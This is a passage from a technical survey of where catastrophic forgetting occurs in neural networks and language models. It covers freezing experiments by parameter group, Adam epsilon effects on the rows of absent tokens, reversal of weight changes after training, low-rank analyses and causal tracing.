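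Gu and Feng also scored each parameter's importance by multiplying the activation it produces by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. To check the scores, they set parameters to zero in the network trained only on general text. Zeroing the highest-scoring parameters first usually did the most harm. These parameters also moved furthest during later training, and Gu and Feng concluded that their excessive movement caused the forgetting, though the evidence is only a correlation. They suggested freezing the important parameters but did not test this.

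In image classifiers, Ramasesh and colleagues traced forgetting to the higher layers. Their networks learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. They first compared activations before and after new-task training, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of activations at one depth, with one row per image and the column averages subtracted, then

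$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the images have kept the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scaling. Activations in the lower layers stayed similar, while those in the higher layers changed a lot. However, CKA measures change rather than damage, and it misses a shift that is the same for every image, because subtracting the averages removes it.

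Ramasesh and colleagues froze blocks of layers from the bottom up. Freezing the lowest blocks barely affected accuracy on the new task, so the new task did not require those layers to change. They did not report how much forgetting this freezing prevented.

The researchers got more direct evidence by resetting some blocks to their old values after training on the new task. Resetting the highest blocks raised accuracy on the old task much more than resetting the lowest ones.

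Another of their experiments nearly measures how much of the forgetting is caused by changes to the top blocks. They gave each task its own copy of the top blocks, so the old task's copy stayed fixed while the shared lower blocks trained on the new task. When each task had its own copy of two blocks, all three types of network kept a large part of the accuracy they would otherwise have lost.

Training only the new output layer for up to five epochs before training the whole network reduced forgetting without lowering accuracy on the new task. Some of the forgetting may therefore come from adapting the shared layers to an output layer that is still random.

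### Freezing by place and gradient size

Han and colleagues divided the network much more finely. They trained six language models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean text, without any old data. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on English text and code.

They divided each model into input embeddings, output embeddings and the body (everything else). They then grouped the parameters in each part into bands by $\sqrt{\hat v_i}$, the running measure of gradient size that Adam uses to scale each step. The lowest band is below $10^{-6}$, the middle one is between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and the upper one is between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. In each run, they froze one band in one part of the model.

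The table shows the percentage of forgetting removed in five of the models, with the percentage change in learning in brackets:

| Model | Output embeddings, lowest band | Body, equal number of parameters | Body, middle band | Body, upper band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4 (+5.2) | 11.2 (+7.5) | −28.8 (−17.6) | 56.3 (−40.7) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 (+2.0) | 0.4 (+0.2) | 20.7 (−5.4) | 43.8 (−23.8) |
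| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 (+0.1) | 2.9 (−0.4) | 28.4 (−4.9) | 57.0 (−13.5) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 (+1.6) | 4.4 (−0.4) | 36.9 (−8.8) | 25.5 (−1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0 (+4.4) | 12.3 (−9.4) | 4.9 (−2.9) | 26.8 (−36.3) |

Freezing the lowest band of the output embeddings removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting and did not reduce learning. Freezing the lowest band of the input embeddings or the body changed forgetting by less than 3%. (Qwen uses one table for input and output embeddings, so it has no separate input result.)

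The lowest band contains about three quarters or more of the output embeddings but at most 1.4% of the body, so these runs froze very different numbers of parameters. The second column of results corrects for this by reporting runs that froze as many body parameters as the lowest output band contained, starting with those with the smallest gradients. This removed only 0.4% to 12.3% of the forgetting.

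In four of the five models, freezing one of the higher body bands removed more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings, but it also reduced learning by 9% to 41%. Han and colleagues conclude that forgetting and learning occur in separate regions. OLMo fits this conclusion less well, because freezing its upper body band removed a quarter of the forgetting and reduced learning by only 1%.

Most of these figures are averages of two runs. The results for Pythia-410M are especially uncertain, since the amount it learned varied by up to 19% between ordinary runs.

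Pythia-160M was an exception. At the learning rate at which it learned the most Korean, its old-task loss rose by more than 3 nats, and freezing the lowest output band increased forgetting by 6%. At a thirtieth of that rate, freezing the same band reduced forgetting by 69%. Where forgetting occurs therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on its design.

### Why the rows of absent tokens move

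The softmax gradient and Adam's scaling together explain this. A token that never occurs in the Korean text is never the correct answer, so every gradient pushes the token's output row away from the final vector $h$. The gradient is tiny because the token's probability is tiny, but its direction stays much the same.

If a parameter's gradient stays constant, Adam moves it by a fraction $\sqrt{\hat v}/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ of the learning rate at each step. Using gradient sizes typical of the two places, the fractions are:

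| Place and gradient size | Default $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output embeddings, $5\times10^{-8}$ | 83% | 0.05% |
| Body, $10^{-5}$ | 99.9% | 9% |

With the default $\epsilon$, a gradient 200 times smaller produces nearly the same step.

Input embedding rows, by contrast, change only when their token occurs. In the models with separate input and output tables, 35% to 51% of the input-embedding parameters never received a gradient. This would explain why freezing the input embeddings had so little effect.

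Han and colleagues measured how consistently parameters moved in one direction over 120 updates in three models. Parameters in the lowest band moved mostly one way, with a net displacement of 67% to 90% of the distance they travelled, compared with 25% to 43% for parameters with the largest gradients. These figures cover whole models, not just the output embeddings.

A further test isolated the output embeddings. In three models trained on Korean, a single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the squared movement of the rows for absent tokens, compared with 3% to 13% for frequent tokens.

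The mechanism also predicts that this direction should be opposite to the average final vector on the new text. The cosine between the predicted and actual directions was 0.40 in Qwen trained on Korean and 0.65 in Pythia-1.4B trained on mathematics, compared with about 0.03 and 0.02 by chance. Both fell short of the 0.7 threshold the researchers had set in advance, so the explanation seems broadly right but incomplete.

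The movement probably harms the old task in the same way as in class-incremental learning. Final vectors on English text partly resemble those on Korean text, so lowering an English token's score on Korean text also lowers it on English text.

### Raising epsilon on the output matrix

This explanation suggests raising $\epsilon$ from the default $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output matrix alone. Rows with tiny gradients then almost stop moving, while rows with larger gradients can still learn.

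Han and colleagues tested this in eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. In the seven that trained stably, it reduced forgetting by 39% to 68%. For example, the increase in old-task loss shrank from 0.629 to 0.202 nats in Qwen and from 0.101 to 0.035 in Pythia-12B. The models learned as much Korean as before or slightly more. Pythia-410M was again less reliable. Over six runs instead of three, its forgetting fell by an average of 33% and it learned 7% less.

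The benefit is not specific to $\epsilon$. In five models, freezing the rows of tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times gave similar results, and so did updating a row only when its token appeared in the batch. In Qwen, lowering the embedding learning rate to a tenth worked about as well.

Further runs on Qwen, with 1% of the training data replayed, tested whether the choice of rows matters:

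| Change to the output matrix | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|
| All rows frozen | 74.4% | −4.4% |
| Random 96.6% of rows frozen | 66.4% | −4.4% |
| Rarest 96.6% of rows frozen | 68.2% | −0.2% |
| $\epsilon$ raised | 72.1% | +0.3% |

Freezing random rows protected the old task almost as well as freezing the rarest ones, but it reduced learning more. The similar protection is not surprising, since each selection covered 96.6% of the rows and at least 93% of the rows must therefore be in both. In a smaller test without replay, freezing a random 56% of rows removed only 12% of the forgetting, while freezing the parameters in the lowest band removed 43%. The lowest band contained about 40% more parameters than the random rows, which may explain part of the difference.

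Han and colleagues also checked whether the lower loss meant better performance. Training Pythia-6.9B on mathematics lowered its average score on five benchmarks by 3.2 points with the default $\epsilon$ and by 0.5 points with a higher one. Much of this difference came from LAMBADA, on which the model trained with the higher $\epsilon$ scored better than the original. On the other four benchmarks, the average score fell by 3.8 points with the default $\epsilon$ and by 1.7 points with the higher one.

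LoRA provides another test, because it normally leaves the output matrix fixed. Training that matrix too increased forgetting in Qwen from 0.12 to 2.82 nats. Raising $\epsilon$ on the matrix removed 91% of that. The adapter runs used ten times the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning, so the size of the increase does not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

### Editing the same rows afterwards

Han and colleagues removed the shared direction in which the rows of absent tokens had moved during training. This repaired little of the forgetting, which suggests that the damage is not simply stored in those rows. The best partial removal reversed 0.7% of the forgetting in OLMo, 2.5% in Qwen and 4.6% in Pythia-1.4B. Removing the direction completely erased between 8% and 134% of the learning. A loss above 100% means that the model became worse at Korean than it was before training on it.

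Restoring the rows completely was even worse. In Qwen runs with 1% replay, it increased forgetting by 12% early in training and by 69% at the end, whereas freezing the rows of rare tokens throughout training had removed 68% of the forgetting under similar conditions.

Part of the reason is that the rows also moved outside the shared direction, and these individual movements apparently compensated for the shared one. When the researchers removed the individual movements and kept the shared one, forgetting rose to between 1.6 and 2.4 times its previous level, while learning fell by less than 2%. Freezing the rows from the start makes this compensation unnecessary, but editing them later can destroy it. The body may also have adapted, but the evidence was inconclusive.

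Moving all of the network's parameters partway back towards their old values worked better, perhaps because it shrinks the damage and the compensation together. In Qwen, a small move reversed 11% of the forgetting and lost 1% of the learning, while a move halfway back reversed 81% of the forgetting and lost 30% of the learning.

### How the location changes with the data

Korean text leaves most English tokens unused. Han and colleagues measured such gaps as vocabulary deficiency, the share of positions in old text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, vocabulary deficiency was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean.

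Forgetting followed the same order. In Pythia-410M, old-task loss rose by 0.043 nats after training on mathematics, 0.080 after code and 0.657 after Korean. However, the Korean run used a learning rate more than three times that of the other runs. Training on code at that higher rate raised the loss by 0.325 nats, so the learning rate accounts for much of the gap. Vocabulary deficiency did not reliably predict the ranking of forgetting across models.

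To vary the vocabulary while keeping the kind of task the same, the researchers trained models to follow instructions in English or in Korean. The results for two Pythia models show the percentage of forgetting removed, again with the change in learning in brackets:

| Change during training | 410M, English | 1.4B, English | 410M, Korean | 1.4B, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers frozen | 16.0 (−1.0) | 7.0 (−0.5) | 42.7 (−0.7) | 30.2 (+0.4) |
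| MLP layers frozen | 27.9 (−5.8) | 39.7 (−3.7) | 8.2 (−23.1) | 47.8 (−16.3) |
| Output embeddings frozen | 2.7 (−1.2) | 0.3 (+0.1) | −3.7 (+3.0) | −1.6 (+0.5) |
| $\epsilon$ raised on output embeddings | 14.6 (−0.1) | 5.6 (−0.3) | 29.8 (+6.2) | 33.1 (+0.9) |

With English instructions, which bring no new vocabulary, the MLP layers accounted for the largest share of forgetting. With Korean instructions, raising $\epsilon$ on the output embeddings removed two to six times as much forgetting as it did with English. The MLP layers' share was lower with Korean than with English in the smaller model but higher in the larger one, where the two runs also used different learning rates. The training data therefore affect where forgetting occurs, but forgetting does not simply move from one part of the model to another.

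Raising $\epsilon$ in the body is a possible remedy for forgetting with English instructions. It removed 36% of the forgetting in Qwen without a clear downside, and 33% in Pythia-1.4B, where it also reduced learning by 7%. Body parameters with small gradients may still be learning something useful, whereas the row of a token absent from the new data has nothing to learn from it.

Differences in data may also explain why freezing the bottom layers has had conflicting results. In the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, freezing them prevented over a third of the loss. When Qwen was trained on Korean text, however, freezing the lowest six blocks increased forgetting by 2.5% and reduced learning by 11%.

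### Whole matrices and single rows

The instruction results also depend on how finely the experiment divides the model. With Korean instructions, freezing the whole output matrix in the two Pythia models slightly increased forgetting, but raising $\epsilon$ on the same matrix reduced forgetting by about 30%. A researcher who froze only whole matrices would have concluded that the output embeddings did not contribute to forgetting.

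Han and colleagues suggest that the rows of frequent tokens move in ways that protect the old task, so freezing the whole matrix prevents both the damage and the protection. They have not shown this directly, because their edits after training changed only the rows of absent tokens. The suggestion also does not fit every case. When TinyLlama trained on ordinary Korean text, freezing the whole output matrix removed 47.0% of the forgetting, nearly the same as the 47.2% removed by raising $\epsilon$. Freezing only the rows of frequent tokens would test the idea.

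The division matters within MLP layers as well. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained models that process images and text on five skills in turn, including counting objects and reading clocks. They measured forgetting on eight other benchmarks. For LLaVA-OneVision, the average changes in percentage points were:

| Parts of the language model trained | New skills | Other benchmarks |
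|---|---|---|
| All | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| MLP layers | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| MLP layers except the down-projection | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention layers | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Freezing the down-projection, the last matrix in each MLP layer, prevented most of the forgetting caused by training the MLP layers, and the model still learned almost as well. In two other models, it prevented about half. Training the down-projection doesn't always cause much forgetting, since the LoKI method described earlier trained only selected rows of it and caused little.

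### Shares that do not add up

The causal shares of parameter groups don't have to add up to 100%, because freezing one group also removes its interactions with the others. In the Korean experiment by Han and colleagues, the shares of all nine combinations of place and band add up to about 123% in TinyLlama and 70% in Pythia-410M. In LLaVA-OneVision, training only the attention layers removed 97% of the forgetting, and training only the MLP layers removed 33%.

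*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) studies a different problem but reports an extreme case. Image classifiers were trained on pictures with a small digit in the corner that usually indicated the class. On pictures where the digit didn't help, these networks made more errors than networks trained on such pictures from the start.

The last layer's share of these extra errors was about zero or about 80%, depending on how the other layers were trained. Training the last layer on the helpful digits and all the other layers on the unhelpful ones produced almost none of the extra errors. Training only the last layer on the unhelpful digits, and the others on the helpful ones, removed 76% to 81% of them. A freezing experiment on forgetting could give answers that differ as much for one group of parameters, depending on which other groups are left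 unfrozen.

### Attention and the amount learned

The role of the attention layers in forgetting is still unclear. In the Pythia models trained on Korean instructions, freezing these layers reduced forgetting by 30% to 43% while barely reducing learning. But attention layers hold many parameters, and Han and colleagues did not freeze an equal number elsewhere for comparison. They leave open whether attention layers contribute to forgetting directly or only by affecting how the output embeddings move.

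The results of Zhu and colleagues seem to conflict with these findings. Training attention alone caused little forgetting in LLaVA-OneVision and none in Qwen2.5-VL, though it lowered the average by 7.7 points in LLaVA-NeXT. The two sets of results can both be right if changes to attention cause forgetting mainly in combination with changes to other layers.

Training attention alone may also cause little forgetting because the model learns less. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model to answer questions about 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. They then tested it on other facts that it had known before training:

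| Parts trained | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| MLP layers except the down-projection | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Down-projection only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, but with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Models that learned more new facts generally forgot more old ones, regardless of which parts were trained. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how many new facts the model learns rather than on which parameters are trained. When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned how to answer the questions but almost none of the new facts, so on this view the attention result does not show that forgetting happens in the MLP layers.

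However, a model can learn new facts with much less of this forgetting. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized changes to the model's output probabilities, the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty, and accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15.

The same objection applies to the higher body bands in the Korean experiment, because freezing most of them also reduced learning substantially. Researchers could address it by comparing ordinary and frozen runs at the point where both have learned the same amount. The objection is much weaker for the output embeddings, because freezing their lowest band reduced forgetting without reducing learning.

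## Reversing part of the change after training

Freezing a group of parameters changes how the rest of the network trains. A reversal test leaves training alone. Researchers take the trained network, undo one part of the weight change and test the old task again. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_T$ are the parameters before and after new-task training and $D$ is the part they undo, then

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{L_A(\theta_T) - L_A(\theta_T - D)}{L_A(\theta_T) - L_A(\theta_0)} .$$

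If reversing $D$ restores performance on the old task without any retraining, the knowledge had survived and $D$ was hiding it. This holds only if $D$ is too simple to contain the knowledge. Undoing the entire change also restores performance, but only because it brings back the old network. A good test therefore undoes a small part of the change, compares the effect with that of a random change of the same size, and measures the damage to the new task. A failed reversal is much less informative, because other weights may have adapted to $D$, as they apparently did when Han and colleagues edited output embeddings after training.

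### Old facts that return without replay

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with attention layers but no MLP layers, on invented biographies. The biographies covered two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, and gave six facts about each person, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each kind of fact, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's came from the other half.

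After learning all these facts, the model trained on 500 new people and no old ones. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of A fell to 12% in about 50 steps, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined to 29% by step 1,200. In a version with MLP layers, recall of A fell to 53%, rose to 93% and then declined to 73%.

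The training data contained nothing about group A, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse. Zheng and colleagues had to retrain on old questions to reveal spurious forgetting, but here training on new facts was enough. At the lowest point in the first model, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 86% of A's facts, and the answers that outranked it came from the other half.

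### A minimal memory model

Palit and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a two-layer network that stores facts as pairs of a key (the question) and a value (the answer). The key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i ,$$

where all facts share the vector $\mu$, and $e_i$ is a random vector for that fact alone. The shared part stands for the similar wording of questions about, say, birthplaces. The network computes a hidden state $h_i = W_1k_i$, rescales it to a fixed length, and multiplies it by a second matrix, $W_2$, to score the possible answers. In the main simulations $\alpha$ was 0.5, and groups A, B and the new facts had 128 facts each.

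The shared part of the keys makes old states move together. Let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state. A gradient step on that fact changes $W_1$ by $-\eta\,\delta_b k_b^\top$, so the hidden state of an old fact $a$ moves by

$$-\eta\,(k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\eta\,\alpha\,\delta_b ,$$

because the random parts of two keys are nearly perpendicular. Averaged over the new facts, every old state moves by about $-\eta\alpha\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average of the $\delta_b$. This is the common shift.

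The shift is large only if the errors on the new facts push in the same direction. At first the network spreads its predictions for new questions over both halves of the answers, but the correct answers are all in B's half, so every error includes a push towards that half. If the new answers came from both halves, these pushes would mostly cancel.

Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 5, the next best answer in its half scores 3, and the best answer in the other half scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to every score in the other half, that half's best answer rises to 6 and beats the correct answer. The correct answer still has the highest score in its own half, and subtracting 4 from every score in the other half makes it the highest overall again.

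Normalisation explains the recovery. Since every rescaled state has the same length, a larger shared part leaves less room for the individual part that distinguishes one fact from another. Early in training, the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so shrinking them lowers the loss. Once they point to the right answers, shrinking them raises the loss, and training withdraws the shift. If $s$ is the size of the shift, $\sigma$ the size of the individual parts and $d$ the number of hidden units, the shift changes at approximately the rate

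$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}} .$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. The shared direction can select the right half but not the right answer within it, so $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ soon falls to almost zero. The shift then grows while $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and shrinks once it is positive. Without normalisation the rate is $\alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, so the shift never reverses and the network never recovers the old facts.

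Erosion instead comes from slight overlaps between the random parts of the keys, which make each new fact also move each old state in its own way. Nothing in the equations reverses this fact-specific drift, and it accumulates as long as the new facts produce errors. When the network got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

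The transformer's timing fits this account. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the lowest point came between step 34 and step 100, but the model had always learned 36% to 44% of the new facts by then. This percentage depends on the number of new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, recovery began only when the model had learned 89% of their facts.

### Undoing the common shift

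In the memory model, the part of the change in $W_1$ that acts on $\mu$ produces the common shift. Undoing that part when recall of A was lowest raised recall from 17% to 100%. Undoing it after about 1,000 steps raised recall from 55% to 91%, and the remaining loss came from the fact-specific drift.

For the transformer, Palit and colleagues adjusted the answer scores. For each kind of fact in A, such as birthplaces, they averaged the change in scores since the start of new-task training across all the facts, then subtracted this average from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained. In the version with MLP layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. This is the clearest evidence that the facts had survived, because subtracting the same numbers for every person adds no information about where any one of them was born.

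The collapse was shallower when the researchers kept only the average change, so the common shift did not cause all of it. The shift brings old facts close to the point of failure, and the fact-specific drift then pushes many of them past it.

Preventing the shift did not reduce forgetting in the long run. When Palit and colleagues blocked changes along $\mu$ throughout training in the memory model, the collapse never happened, but recall of A after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts also raised the lowest recall of the others substantially, from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

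### One direction in a pretrained language model

A pretrained model answers questions with many different wordings, so there is no obvious set of states to average. Palit and colleagues therefore looked for the common shift in the weights. A singular value decomposition writes any weight change as a sum

$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top , \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term responds to one input direction $v_k$ and produces output along one direction $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The number of non-zero terms is the rank of the matrix. In the memory model, the part of the change that produces the common shift has rank one and dominates the change early in training. The researchers expected something similar in a real model, so they removed the top term, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$.

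They used OLMo 2 1B, which recalled 87% of 422 real-world facts before the new training. In one run, the new facts described 250 invented people, with employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages assigned at random. In the other, the new facts were the manufacturers of 1,415 real products that the model did not know. At several points, they removed the top term from the change in each of the 112 attention and MLP matrices. As a control, they removed a random rank-one matrix of the same size instead.

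| New facts | Step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

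At step 80 with invented people, removing one direction per matrix reversed 83% of the loss, and removing a random one reversed none.

The edit also made the model lose many new facts, so it might simply have returned the model to an earlier point in training. To check, the researchers compared the edited model with the unedited one at the point in training when both recalled the same share of new facts. With real products, that share was 34%, and the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts while the unedited one recalled 73%. The edit therefore did more than return the model to an earlier point. This is still weaker evidence that the old facts survived than the result of subtracting an average score, because the removed directions contain hundreds of thousands of numbers and could affect individual facts differently.

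Without the edit, recall of old facts partly recovered after training on invented people but kept falling after training on real products. Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to whether the new questions contain clues to their answers. An invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, so the shared direction stops being useful once the model favours the right group of answers. The name of a car model suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction continues to help and training never removes it. The explanation fits the memory model, but the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

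### Damage spread over many weights

These results raise a difficulty for any method that ranks single weights. A rank-one change moves the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by $\sigma u_iv_j$. If the change is spread evenly over a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, each weight accounts for one four-millionth of its squared size. In OLMo, the top direction held about 15% of the squared size of a typical matrix's change. Spread evenly, it would move a typical weight only about 0.4 times as far as all other directions combined.

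A list of the weights that moved furthest might miss such a change entirely, and restoring a few weights would barely reduce it. Some weights could move much more than others if the direction were concentrated in a few rows or columns, but Palit and colleagues do not report how evenly it was spread.

The path contributions described earlier could still detect the change in a whole matrix, because many tiny contributions would add up. But the common shift raises old-task loss during the collapse and lowers it during the recovery, so the total for the whole run could be small even if the shift caused most of the collapse. Calculating a separate total for each phase would avoid this.

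Larger groups of weights do have distinct roles. In the attention-only transformer, restoring the attention value and output matrices at the lowest point removed 84% of the common shift, while restoring the query and key matrices removed 11%. With MLP layers added, the MLP weights accounted for 46% and the value and output matrices for 47%. The shift thus appeared wherever the network could store associations, which depended on the architecture.

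Other reversal tests also point to a small set of directions. In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-arm controller, an image classifier and a GPT-2 language model on four tasks each. They used random matrix theory to predict the range of singular values a random weight matrix would have, and treated directions with singular values outside that range as shaped by learning. Undoing the part of a later task's weight change that involved these directions lowered old-task loss in 16 of 18 comparisons. Undoing changes that involved the same number of directions inside the range helped much less.

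However, the same edit badly damaged performance on the task the network had just learned, apparently because old and new knowledge depend on the same directions in these networks. Kallel and colleagues also kept GPT-2's embeddings and output matrix fixed after the first task, which rules out the kind of forgetting that Han and colleagues found in those parameters.

Protecting the learned directions during training worked better than reversal. In the image classifier, it reduced forgetting from 54% to 28% of what the network had originally gained on each task, and the network learned new tasks almost as well. Protecting the same number of other directions reduced forgetting to 51%. In GPT-2, protecting the learned directions reduced forgetting by only about a tenth.

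With LoRA, reversal can do much less harm to performance on the new task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA often adds strong singular directions unlike any in the original weight matrix, which they call intruder dimensions. Shrinking these after training substantially improved the model's predictions on the kind of text it was originally trained on and barely reduced performance on the new task. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts which layers will develop intruder dimensions. In interventions of equal size, those layers accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as the others.

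### Low-rank forgetting in the outputs

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, a workshop paper, argue that forgetting is concentrated in a few patterns of change in the network's outputs. They list the outputs for all old examples in one long vector $f_A$ and forecast its change from the network as it stands before new-task training:

$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}\, r_B , \qquad K_{AB} = J_AJ_B^\top .$$

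The matrices $J_A$ and $J_B$ contain the derivatives of the old-task and new-task outputs with respect to every parameter. $K_{AB}$ therefore measures how much a parameter change that alters the new-task outputs also alters the old-task outputs, and $K_{BB}$ measures the same effect among the new-task outputs. The vector $r_B$ is the network's initial error on the new task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of an optional penalty on changing the parameters.

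The formula is exact for a linear output layer on top of fixed features, trained to convergence with squared error. For full fine-tuning it is only a local approximation, so it doesn't solve the difficulty Su and Zhang had in forecasting forgetting when parameters move far from their starting values.

The eigenvectors of $K_{AA} = J_AJ_A^\top$ are patterns of change across the old outputs, ranked by how strongly parameter movements can produce them. On Split MNIST, with 500 old outputs, one pattern accounted for 78% of the squared change and six accounted for 97%. When Hidekel and Raviv replaced the real new-task error in the formula with random numbers of the same overall size, the largest pattern accounted for only 1%. The concentration therefore depends on how the two tasks are related, not just on the network.

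Low rank here means something different from the single direction in OLMo, because a change confined to a few output patterns can still involve every weight. The memory model connects the two ideas, since its shared keys make it easiest to move all the old hidden states together. For 128 old facts with $\alpha = 0.5$, this common shift has an eigenvalue of about 64, while the other patterns average 0.5.

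Hidekel and Raviv also show that identifying the right parameters may not be enough to protect the old task. The importance scores in Elastic Weight Consolidation ranked parameters almost exactly by their involvement in the ten most vulnerable output patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.996. But the method's penalty roughly halved the change both inside and outside those patterns. It reduced the squared change inside them from 177,000 to 85,000, while penalising the patterns directly reduced it to 25. Penalising each weight separately reduces how far the weights move but doesn't stop them from jointly producing a harmful pattern.

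The comparison favours the direct penalty in one respect, because the penalty uses stored old examples throughout new-task training. Its advantage over Elastic Weight Consolidation also depends on the shared output layer. When each CIFAR-10 task had its own output layer, Elastic Weight Consolidation reached 88.4% accuracy and the direct penalty reached at most 86.3%.

### Finding a location and choosing a repair

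Knowing where a network stores something may not show where to repair it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a question, copies the original activations back into a few layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix.

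Edits did not work better in the layers that tracing had identified. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME succeeded almost everywhere, so there was little variation to explain. But with other editing methods and goals, including erasing facts, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

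Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit in one layer can then override information from another, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the repaired layer caused the problem.

This objection is weaker for reversal tests because a reversal can only undo changes that training made, whereas ROME searches for any change that produces the desired answer. In OLMo, Palit and colleagues also chose the directions to remove without using the old facts. But undoing a change in one layer might still compensate for damage in another.

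Causal tracing also can't separate a layer that stores a fact from one that passes it on, because it copies activations, which contain the results of all earlier computation. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, moved weights instead. They trained four language models on invented facts about films and actors, then ran each original model with the newly trained weights at only some positions in the text. Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them at all other positions recovered almost none.

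Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, used a similar transplant on a model that had learned facts about people from images and text. Transplanting the MLP weights alone had about 80% of the effect of transplanting both MLP and attention weights, and transplanting the attention weights alone had 58%, so the two effects overlap. When the researchers transplanted MLP layers from the bottom up, the gain per layer was largest in layers 8 to 15, close to the layers 7 to 12 that tracing had identified. Each layer's gain depends on this order, because the layers below it had already been transplanted.

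Tracing did help Ko and colleagues choose where to edit when they trained the model to erase facts about particular people. Restricting the updates to the MLP layers identified by tracing reduced the damage to the model's other abilities. This is compatible with the earlier negative result from Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts the best layer for each individual fact. Ko and colleagues instead chose one set of layers for a whole class of facts and aimed to limit side effects.

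Both transplant studies concern newly learned facts. To study forgetting, researchers could transplant weights in both directions, putting old weights into the changed network and changed weights into the old one. A large gap between the two results would show that the damage comes mainly from the combination of changes, as in the two-weight product network described earlier.

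## Tracking features instead of weights

Removing one direction from each of OLMo's weight changes reversed most of its forgetting, even though that direction may have moved each weight only slightly. Examining single weights may therefore be a poor way to locate stored knowledge. Many interpretability researchers instead study features, the patterns a network detects, such as a dog's ear, a grassy background or French text.

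They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. If $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present in input $x$, and $\phi_i$ is its feature vector, the layer's activation vector is

$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i .$$

### More features than units

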